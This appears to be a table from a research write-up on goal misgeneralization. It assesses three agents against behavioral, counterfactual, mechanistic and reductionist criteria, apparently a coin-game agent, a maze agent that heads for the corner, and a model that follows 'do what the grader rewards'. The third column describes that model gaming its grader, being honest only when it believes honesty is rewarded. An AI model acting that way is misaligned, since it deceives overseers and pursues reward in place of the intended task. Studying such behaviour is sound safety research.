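| Behavioral criterion | Differs: "go right" fits better than "get the coin" | Differs in part: it reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a fork, but often heads for the corner in the rest | Differs on the promise task: "do what the grader rewards" fits best of four candidates. Unknown for its behavior as a whole |
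| Counterfactual criterion | Differs: it heads for the end even with the coin in front of it. Unknown whether the coin is one of several reasons | Differs in part: moving the cheese changes its route only some of the time. Unknown whether it would adapt in order to reach the corner | Differs on several coding tasks: its choices follow its beliefs about the grader. Unknown whether approval is an end or a means |
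| Mechanistic criterion | Unknown | Differs in part: the cheese's location steers some choices, and a corner vector can steer others. Unknown what sets the balance | Unknown |
| Goal reductionist | Falls short when the coin is away from the end. Unknown in untested kinds of level | Falls short more often when the cheese is far from the fork or the corner. Unknown outside such mazes | Falls short on the promise task unless it believes the grader rewards honesty. Unknown in untested settings |
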